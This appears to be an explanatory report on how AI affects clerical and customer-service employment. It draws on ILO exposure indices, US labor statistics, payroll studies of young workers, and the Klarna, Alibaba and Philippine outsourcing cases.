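The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency, ranks clerical jobs as the most exposed to AI. Its 2025 index, made with a Polish research institute, draws on nearly 30,000 job descriptions, worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that the highest exposure category covers 4.7 percent of women's jobs worldwide and 2.4 percent of men's. In high-income countries, it covers 9.6 percent of women's jobs and, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Change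 The Job Market Forever* (2026), 3.5 percent of men's. The difference is mostly because so many clerical workers are women.

A March 2026 ILO brief found that 16 percent of occupations dominated by women were in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3 percent of those dominated by men. In high-income countries, 41 percent of all jobs had some exposure, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. The 2025 figure for high-income countries was 34 percent. Jobs can't have changed that much in a year, so the increase more likely comes from differences in data or method.

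Poor countries have lower exposure mostly because fewer people there work in offices, not because AI can do less for those who do. Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their own tasks AI could do, and people in high-income countries gave answers about 10 percentage points lower than people elsewhere.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has improved far more than the scores show. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, a test made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 real freelance projects, which took professionals more than 25 hours each on average and were worth nearly $600 apiece. An AI agent must complete each project in full, and judges decide whether a client who had hired a professional would accept the result.

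In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, or 38. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent, or 99, for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21 percent.

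These projects come from software development, design, architecture, data analysis and animation, so the results are direct evidence about freelance designers and analysts but only indirect evidence about clerks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that projects in tests like this are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work. This limitation matters much more for an executive assistant, who may have to work out what her boss wants before she can start, than for a data entry keyer, whose ordinary work is about as well defined as a test.

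Much of what people ask Claude to do at work is ordinary office work. In Anthropic's 2026 data, 20 percent of work conversations in its chat and office products produced a document or report, 7 percent an email draft and 6 percent an analysis or summary. People also delegate more when the software can work by itself. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code, a tool that carries out long tasks on its own, people typically gave a single instruction.

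The users Anthropic surveyed thought AI could do more of their work than the company's observed exposure scores suggest. Over a third expected it to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share it could already do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, often because they thought it lacked judgment and knowledge of their workplace. Probably few respondents were clerks, though, since about 30 percent worked in computing and only 12 percent were women, who hold most clerical jobs.

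The newer tools also change how to read the 2023 ratings, in which raters gave half a point to tasks that needed extra software. Companies have since built much of that software. If all of it now existed, the secretary's exposure in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting these tasks in full would raise the average human rating from 0.47 to 0.71 for occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, but only from 0.16 to 0.24 for those that take three months to a year of preparation. The second group includes customer service representatives and bank tellers, but also many manual workers, who lower its average.

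### Are clerks more exposed than other desk workers?

The scores are good evidence that AI can do more office work than in-person work. They can't show how long the difference will last, because they mostly measure what language software can do. Nursing assistants score 0.04 because a chatbot can't lift a patient, and a good lifting robot would not change that score.

The evidence that clerks are more exposed than other desk workers is much weaker. Only the ILO clearly ranks them first, perhaps because it looks for tasks that AI could automate, whereas Eloundou and colleagues also count tasks that AI would speed up. In other studies, programmers, writers and analysts score as high as clerks or higher. Brookings notes that researchers have not agreed on a measure, so people can probably find a score that supports the ranking they prefer.

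Clerical occupations also differ from one another. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers are near the top of Anthropic's list, just below programmers. In Microsoft's scores, secretaries are well below information and record clerks and level with business operations specialists. This is roughly the difference the bundling models predicted between jobs with one main task and jobs with many.

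Equal exposure to AI need not lead to equal job losses. If AI makes software much cheaper, companies may order much more of it and still need their programmers. In the earlier insurance example, cheaper claims processing would bring in few extra customers, so clerks are more at risk than programmers.

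## Are clerical and support jobs shrinking because of AI?

American employers had about 465,000 fewer office and administrative support jobs in May 2025 than a year before, a drop of 2.6 percent. That alone is weak evidence that AI displaces clerks, because their number was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by comparing occupations with high and low exposure to AI, workers of different ages, and firms that use AI with firms that don't. Most find no collapse of employment in exposed jobs. Several find that people in their early twenties have had more trouble getting those jobs since 2022, but they disagree about the cause.

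### The official counts

In November 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a list of 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect, and said the list was not exhaustive. Seven are clerical: customer service representatives, procurement clerks, credit clerks and four kinds of secretary. The others include sales representatives, paralegals, graphic designers, interpreters and radio announcers, according to Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*.

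Employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, which reprints a Bloomberg story. A gain of 131,000 medical secretary jobs, almost exactly as many as customer service representatives lost, hid most of the decline. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent, for the second year in a row.

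Clerical jobs account for all of that loss. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics tables, the six clerical occupations on the list other than medical secretaries lost 176,000 jobs, or 3.4 percent. The six sales occupations on the list gained about 32,000.

The list leaves out several large clerical occupations, such as bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. The table includes them and compares the latest year with the five years before it. The May 2019 figures come from an older edition of the same Bureau of Labor Statistics survey.

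| Occupation | Jobs, May 2019 (thousands) | Jobs, May 2024 (thousands) | Jobs, May 2025 (thousands) | Average yearly change, 2019–24 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All office and administrative support | 19,528 | 18,218 | 17,753 | −1.4% | −2.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,919 | 2,726 | 2,596 | −1.4% | −4.8% |
| General office clerks | 2,956 | 2,511 | 2,465 | −3.2% | −1.8% |
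| Secretaries, except executive, legal and medical | 2,038 | 1,738 | 1,707 | −3.1% | −1.8% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,513 | 1,456 | 1,374 | −0.8% | −5.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 1,057 | 965 | 910 | −1.8% | −5.6% |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 705 | 858 | 817 | +4.0% | −4.8% |
| Medical secretaries | 605 | 831 | 962 | +6.6% | +15.8% |
| Executive secretaries | 543 | 473 | 460 | −2.7% | −2.7% |
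| Bank tellers | 442 | 339 | 329 | −5.2% | −2.9% |
| Data entry keyers | 160 | 135 | 127 | −3.3% | −6.1% |

The whole group lost 465,000 jobs in the latest year, compared with the roughly 250,000 it would have lost at its 2019–24 pace. Customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and data entry keyers lost jobs faster than before, but general office clerks, ordinary secretaries and bank tellers lost them more slowly. The number of customer service representatives fell only 2 percent in the four years to May 2023, to 2.86 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and then fell almost 5 percent in each of the next two years.

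This is roughly the order that the bundling models predicted, with data entry keyers losing jobs faster than secretaries. Receptionists fit the models less well, since their work is more varied. Shipping clerks don't fit at all. They lost jobs at the same rate as customer service representatives, even though their work includes physical tasks, such as unloading trucks, that a chatbot can't do. Their number had grown by more than a fifth between 2019 and 2024, so employers were probably cutting back after a hiring boom. Customer service had no such boom, at least between May 2019 and May 2023.

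Because these counts pool three years of answers, a one-year change is closer to a three-year average. The 2019–24 period also includes the pandemic and the first year and a half of ChatGPT, so it is not a clean pre-AI baseline. A 16 percent rise in medical secretaries within a year is very large for averaged data. Health care has been hiring fast, but some clinics may also have started calling their receptionists medical secretaries, which would mean part of the decline in receptionists is only a change of title.

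Credit clerks show why the earlier pace matters. Their number fell 26 percent after May 2022, the largest decline among the 18 occupations. But it had already fallen 39 percent in the previous three years, from 26,700 in May 2019 to about 16,300 in May 2022, and it rose slightly in the latest year.

### Young workers in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied more recent data, the payroll records of firms that used ADP every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and tracked employment by age from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

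They found that employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones.

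The widely quoted 19 percent is therefore a shortfall relative to other young workers. Employment itself fell by a little over half that much. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

Young workers lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Workers of all ages have left their employers less often since 2022, and departures among young people fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. But hiring of young people fell behind in the most exposed jobs. People starting their careers depend far more on hiring than people who already have jobs, so a general hiring slowdown would also hurt them most. The effect might be larger in exposed occupations because they often require a degree, and graduates enter the job market later. Brynjolfsson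 and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Employment also varied with the type of AI use. In occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, young workers' employment was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. The difference was about 4 percent for workers aged 26 to 30, and small for older workers. Where people mostly worked on tasks together with Claude, there was no such decline among the young, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher. This supports the view that AI is one of the causes, because a general slump in office hiring would have no obvious reason to vary with how people use a chatbot.

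Base pay hardly changed in response to AI exposure. The records leave out bonuses and overtime, which firms may have cut.

### How solid is the 19 percent figure?

The economists present their results as early signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Earlier versions of the paper led with shortfalls of 13 and then 16 percent, from a model that compared jobs within the same firm. The newest version leads with the simpler comparison. The within-firm estimates still point the same way, but they vary in precision and changed more than the simpler comparison did when the economists improved their data.

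Adjusting for education changes the results the most. Jobs exposed to AI are often graduate jobs, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates cut the gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the gap fell from 19 points to 6, and a 6-point gap could be due to chance.

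Young graduates may have done badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. The payroll records cannot show which explanation is right.

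The American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, also shows a much smaller gap than the payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed in the survey, compared with 13.2 points less in the payroll records. The true figure for the survey could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the census data show exposed jobs growing much faster than other jobs. That fits with the growth in medical secretaries, although the sector also includes many other exposed jobs. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

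ADP's clients in the study are also larger than typical firms and have more workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gap runs in the same direction outside their sample, but that its size seems specific to the sample.

### What the payroll records show about clerks

Most of these results group occupations by their exposure to AI, so receptionists and programmers are counted together. Some narrower comparisons come closer to isolating clerical work. When the economists left out computer occupations, the results hardly changed, so programmers alone do not explain them.

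They also looked at occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree. This probably includes most clerical jobs, since only about a fifth of office support workers had a degree in 2015. Employment in these occupations grew overall but fell in those most exposed to AI, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect clerks less than it protects graduates.

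The decline was also steeper for young women than for young men, partly because more of them work in exposed jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the same payroll series, reports substantial declines among early-career customer service workers and software developers, and growth in the number of young home health aides.

### Studies that find little or no effect

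According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it did not depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the decline, because firms that promote AI should then have cut back more on young workers than firms that don't. Encouragement is a rough measure, though, since employees use chatbots without being told to, and managers may hold off hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

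In the United States, most studies of the household survey find no clear effect. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment. Its follow-up study allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and found the same. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, also found no overall effect.

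A study that finds no clear effect may have too little data to detect one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tried to estimate how large an effect the household survey could have missed. American workers reported using AI in 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. By these figures, an hour of AI use saves a little over 20 minutes.

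If employers turned all the time AI saves into job cuts, an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its employment. Two household survey comparisons could not rule out a loss of that size. Meng and Chen's rerun of the Yale comparison could rule out only losses larger than about 3.9 percent, and the other comparison could rule out only those above 4.5 percent.

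Across the economy, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of hours is equivalent to about 2 to 3.5 million jobs, so the surveys are consistent with a large effect, but they are equally consistent with no effect. The calculation assumes that every occupation responds to AI at the same rate, and the two authors chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The margin in the Yale comparison is also narrow, so a slightly different method could reverse the conclusion.

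### Changes inside firms

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used American résumés and job adverts to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, mostly in occupations exposed to AI, while senior employment hardly changed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Adverts for junior jobs also increasingly omitted tasks that AI can do.

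This contradicts the Danish result, and it is hard to say which is more reliable. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may differ in other ways. For example, a software company that hired too many junior staff in 2021 would probably have cut back anyway. Other researchers have found that employment grew faster in sectors more exposed to AI, at least until 2024.

An employer can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 on their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

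Exposure to AI in job advertisements can fall because companies advertise fewer jobs for workers such as data entry clerks, or because they stop listing tasks such as drafting letters in ads for similar jobs. From the third quarter of 2023 on, changes in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure, changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39 percent, and the rest came from the two happening together. Both mattered in junior jobs, while in senior jobs 71 percent of the change came from firms advertising different jobs.

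Counts of jobs by occupation miss the second kind of change, so they may understate how much AI has altered clerical work. But the wording of job adverts can change long before or after the work does, as with the earlier adverts that mentioned Excel.

### Other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, so their effect is difficult to separate from that of AI. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the gap for young workers in the payroll records, from 17.9 points to 17.8. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, which affected goods production more than office work, so it may miss some of the effect. A Census Bureau working paper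 by Tucker, which Meng and Chen cite, found a 12.4 percent employment decline among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

Over-hiring explains a larger part of the change. In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier boom, which left the gap in November 2022 about where it had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction should have stopped once the boom was over, and this one has gone on for more than three years. This is a good reason to doubt that over-hiring explains everything, but some firms may have cut back further than they needed to.

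A weak job market could have a similar effect without new technology. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed jobs also lost ground during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The US has not been in recession since 2022, but firms have been hiring slowly and laying off few people, and the slow hiring hurts young workers.

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Managers may be less willing to train beginners they seldom see, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and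 job adverts instead.

There is better evidence against the remote work explanation for clerks. Bank tellers, receptionists, office and file clerks, and bookkeeping clerks all have fairly high AI exposure, but the classification the economists used counts these as jobs that people can't do from home. Among such jobs, young workers' employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher.

The long decline of clerical work is the most important alternative to AI as an explanation for the official job counts. The share of American jobs in office and administrative support has been falling since about 1980 and was down to 13.3 percent by May 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of these jobs will keep falling through 2035.

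Meng and Chen also tested whether exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before AI. Among 686 occupations in the employer survey, those one standard deviation higher on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure grew about 2.7 percent less between May 2022 and May 2025. The gap between 2016 and 2019 was 1.6 percent, although that could be due to chance. More than half of the later gap may therefore be older than ChatGPT. When the researchers compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as clerks with other clerks, the gap after 2022 was 0.7 percent and could easily be zero.

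### Clerks first, or young workers first?

Clerical jobs are among the first in which employment has visibly fallen, but AI probably explains only a minority of the losses so far. Office and administrative support lost 1.8 million jobs between May 2019 and May 2025, 1.3 million of them by May 2024. The earlier losses began before generative AI was available, and most of the survey responses behind the May 2024 count were collected when few firms had reorganized their work around it. AI is more likely to have contributed to the faster decline since then, particularly in customer service and data entry, which are high on Anthropic's list of observed exposure to AI.

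The timing is clearer for young workers in exposed jobs. Their employment relative to other young workers fell back to its usual level in late 2022 and kept falling, most in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. But young programmers are affected as well as young clerks, so the payroll evidence does not support the claim that clerks are displaced first. It fits better with AI reducing entry-level hiring across many kinds of desk work, though the education and Danish results leave real doubt about how much of the decline AI caused.

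The strongest evidence that AI is reducing clerical employment comes from customer service. After barely changing for four years, the number of representatives fell by 9 percent in the two years after May 2023. The payroll records also show weaker employment among early-career workers in the occupation.

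## What has AI changed in customer service?

Companies use AI in customer service either to answer customers directly or to help human agents do so. In the best-known study, AI assistants made agents about 15 percent faster, and chatbots now handle most simple questions at some companies. But human agents still do much of the work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that made one of the boldest claims about replacing agents with AI, still relied on a few thousand of them more than a year later.

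### What a support agent does

Suppose a customer writes that a jacket she ordered has not arrived. The agent works out what went wrong, proposes a solution such as a refund, and carries it out. He may also need to calm the customer or persuade a seller to agree to the solution. AI can take over or help with each of these tasks.

| Task | Chatbot or voice agent | Assistant for a human agent |
|---|---|---|
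| Find the problem | Questions the customer and looks up the order | Suggests a diagnosis |
| Propose a solution | Offers one directly | Drafts a reply for the agent to send, edit or ignore |
| Carry it out | Issues the refund, if the company lets it | Completes steps in the company's systems when the agent asks |
| Handle disputes and exceptions | Often passes the customer to a person | Suggests wording, while the agent decides |

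A voice agent is a chatbot for telephone calls. It turns the caller's speech into text and its own reply into speech.

Many companies use both kinds of AI. In early 2024, Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, received about 400,000 chat requests a day about refunds, returns and similar problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers started with a chatbot that could look up their orders, and moved to a human agent if it did not solve the problem.

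The average chat with a human agent there lasted nearly eight minutes, but the agent needed only 36 seconds to identify the problem. Agents often had to contact the seller or wait for approval, and they usually had two or three chats open at once. Software that only suggests what to write therefore can't save much of their time.

Software can save more time when it also carries out the solution. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser who wanted to give a customer a discount code used to spend about 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens. Now the adviser types a request. AI has cut the time per case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Shoppers at L'Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can also use AI to track their orders, so some questions about orders may never reach an adviser.

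### The staggered rollout

In 2020, a large American software company began giving its support agents an AI assistant. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses, in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The assistant suggested replies and help documents, and only the agent could see these suggestions. Its developers had trained it on past chats, marking those that came from top performers.

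*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) measured the effect of an AI assistant that a company gave to some of its customer service agents at different times. The company staggered access because only two people ran the training sessions and its budget covered a limited number of users. Managers also trained members of the same team at different times so that enough of them stayed available to customers. The study compared how each agent's work changed after they got the assistant with how other agents' work changed over the same months. The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant.

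With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, a 15 percent increase from 1.97 before. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at the same time. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, but this gap overstates the assistant's effect because the first group was already faster.

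Less skilled agents gained most from the AI assistant. The bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the top fifth did not get faster and their chats became slightly worse. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, because those who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before using it.

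Managers chose who got the assistant first, so they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. In an earlier pilot, the company chose agents at random and the gains were similar, but only 22 agents in that comparison had the assistant.

The study can't show how headcount changed, because the economists had no data on the company's demand for labor, its wages or the skills of the people it hired. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, a 15 percent productivity gain would let the company do the work in 13 percent fewer hours. Industry estimates suggest that 60 percent of contact center agents leave each year, so a typical center could shrink by 13 percent in under three months by not replacing those who leave. But a company could also hire more beginners, since they become useful sooner, or offer customers more help.

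The 15 percent figure also comes from a much weaker generation of AI. The company introduced the assistant mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT came out, and it could only suggest text and documents to agents. Current systems can handle customers directly and issue refunds, which removes some chats from agents' work instead of shortening them. The study is good evidence that AI can spread skilled agents' methods to beginners, but it is little help in predicting how many agents companies will need now.

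### Happier customers, same problems

In early 2024, Alibaba tested a newer assistant in a larger, four-week randomized trial. It gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Agents used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats. Access shortened the average chat by only 1.1 percent, or about five seconds.

Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions raised ratings by 0.18 points. But customers were just as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38 percent of chats. A company that judged the assistant only by customer ratings would therefore have overestimated how many problems it solved.

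At Alibaba, the best-rated fifth of agents got lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers contacted support again. This may be because they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. The software company's top agents also had a small drop in quality, so the effect is probably not specific to Alibaba's system.

### What happened at Klarna?

In February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. He also said that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by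 25 percent.

Those 700 agents are only 23 percent of the 3,000, although the chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats. Some of the human agents may have answered phone calls or emails. But if all the work had been chats, the ones the chatbot handled would have taken agents only about a third as long as the average chat, so it probably got the easy ones.

Most of Klarna's customer service agents work for outside suppliers, so Siemiatkowski could say in 2026 that nobody at Klarna had lost a job (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). Any job losses would have been at the suppliers, which may have moved some agents to other clients.

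In May 2025, Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski said he had gone too far in cutting customer service costs, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025). He planned to recruit remote workers who could log in when they wanted, as Uber drivers do. He hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna still used through suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

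Many headlines described this as a retreat from AI, but OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported that Siemiatkowski said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work. By November, he said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). The company seems to have changed its mind about how easily customers should be able to reach a person, and kept the chatbot for the rest of the work.

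By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting some of its most enthusiastic customers as part-time agents. The chatbot answered easy questions, and chief executive Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience," according to Customer Experience Dive. He said satisfaction scores were "through the roof," but this is weak evidence because he was promoting a new service.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations is still rising. It reached $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14 percent from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Spending grew more slowly than the value of purchases, which rose 18 percent, but faster than the number of active customers, which rose 8 percent, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The spending figure includes other operations, so the cost of support alone may have fallen.

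### From contacts to headcount

Klarna's figures suggest that a chatbot can handle most contacts without replacing most agents. To illustrate why, a hypothetical support center receives 75,000 10-minute contacts a month. Each agent spends 125 hours a month on contacts, so the center needs 100 agents.

A customer service center with 100 agents still needs 60 of them after a new chatbot begins resolving 60 percent of contacts. The chatbot resolves the easy contacts, which used to take agents under seven minutes each, while the remaining ones take 15 minutes. If all contacts took equally long, the center would need only 40 agents.

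The chatbot also makes contacts cheaper and easier. A contact used to cost the company $2.50, with agents paid $15 an hour. The chatbot costs 25 cents per contact, including those it passes on to agents, so the average cost falls to $1.75. The company puts a help button on every page, and customers get in touch 20 percent more often. It also gives its human agents an AI assistant that makes them 15 percent faster.

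| | Contacts reaching an agent | Minutes per contact | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 75,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Chatbot resolves 60 percent | 30,000 | 15 | 60 |
| Customers make 20 percent more contacts | 36,000 | 15 | 72 |
| Assistant makes agents 15 percent faster | 36,000 | 13 | 63 |

The chatbot resolves 60 percent of contacts, but the center ends up with only 37 percent fewer agents. To keep all 100 agents, it would need contacts to rise by about 92 percent. That is unlikely for questions about late parcels, since few people would ask more of them just because asking is easy. If the chatbot could also resolve harder cases, the center would need fewer agents, and if it resolved every contact, the center would need none, however many contacts came in.

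### Support work in the Philippines and India

Contact center and business process companies in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). If that were happening, the Philippines would be among the first places to lose jobs, because foreign companies send so much of their support work there.

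That is growth of about 4 percent, but the industry has lowered its expectations for the wider outsourcing sector, which includes IT services. It had hoped the sector would grow from 1.9 million workers in 2025 to 2.5 million by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times that the old target was probably too ambitious, so the lower one does not prove that AI has reduced hiring.

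Revenue in Philippine outsourcing may grow faster than employment. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the sector's trade association expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028. The top of that range is 26 percent above the $40 billion of 2025, while employment would rise 13 percent in the best case. The association's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, also said its strategy had shifted from adding workers to building skills in AI and higher-value services, according to *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026).

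Automation has begun to take over some tasks in India's outsourcing industry, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). This is evidence that the work is changing, but not that employment has fallen.

Growth in the Philippines also complicates the American figures, because some of the customer service jobs that the US lost may have moved abroad. Even if all 60,000 new Philippine jobs had replaced American ones, they would equal less than half of the 130,000 that the US lost in the year to May 2025. This comparison is rough because other countries take American calls too, and AI may have eliminated Philippine jobs that would otherwise have offset more of the American loss. In the American payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI broadly remained when they took outsourcing into account.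 Offshoring therefore probably explains only part of the decline in customer service jobs.

American politicians may soon make the two causes even harder to separate. Congress is considering a Keep Call Centers in America bill, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, has proposed measures to bring support work back to the US. Punongbayan notes that companies may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rules take effect. If Philippine hiring fell next year, AI might not be the reason, and jobs returning to the US could hide losses to AI there.

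### What the remaining agents do

Agents who work alongside chatbots will probably spend more time on disputes, unusual faults and customers who insist on talking to a person. Salesforce, which sells customer service software, expects Philippine agents to move from repetitive to more complex tasks (Calimag, 2026, *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*). The company has an interest in saying so, but the prediction fits what Klarna and L'Oréal have done.

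Harder work may pay better, but it is also harder to start out in. Recruits have learned on the simple questions that chatbots now answer, and Punongbayan wants companies to replace that training with paid apprenticeships. AI assistants could also replace some of the lost training. At the American software company, they helped most with relatively rare problems and sped up beginners far more than experienced agents. A company that still hires beginners could therefore give them difficult cases sooner than before.

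## Why is physical work harder to automate than office work?

A chatbot can refund a customer whose jacket never arrived, but it can't search the warehouse for the parcel. Seeing, moving and handling things take far more skill than people usually notice, and machines have had much less data to learn these skills from than they had for writing. A robot also has to work safely in places that weren't designed for it. As a result, robots in late 2026 can unload trucks and drive taxis but still fail at many household chores.

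### Two paradoxes

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers in the early 1970s connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers that could already prove theorems. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

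Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers can be good at tasks that are hard for people but very bad at tasks that any toddler manages. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed this to evolution. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic but a million times less capable at seeing and moving.

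David Autor, one of the economists behind the 2003 model of routine work, preferred a different explanation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He drew on Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi's example was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motorcar. Autor pointed out that the rules of arithmetic and logic already exist because people invented them to solve formal problems. Programmers would have to work out the rules for walking or breaking an egg into a bowl from scratch, since nobody invented those skills.

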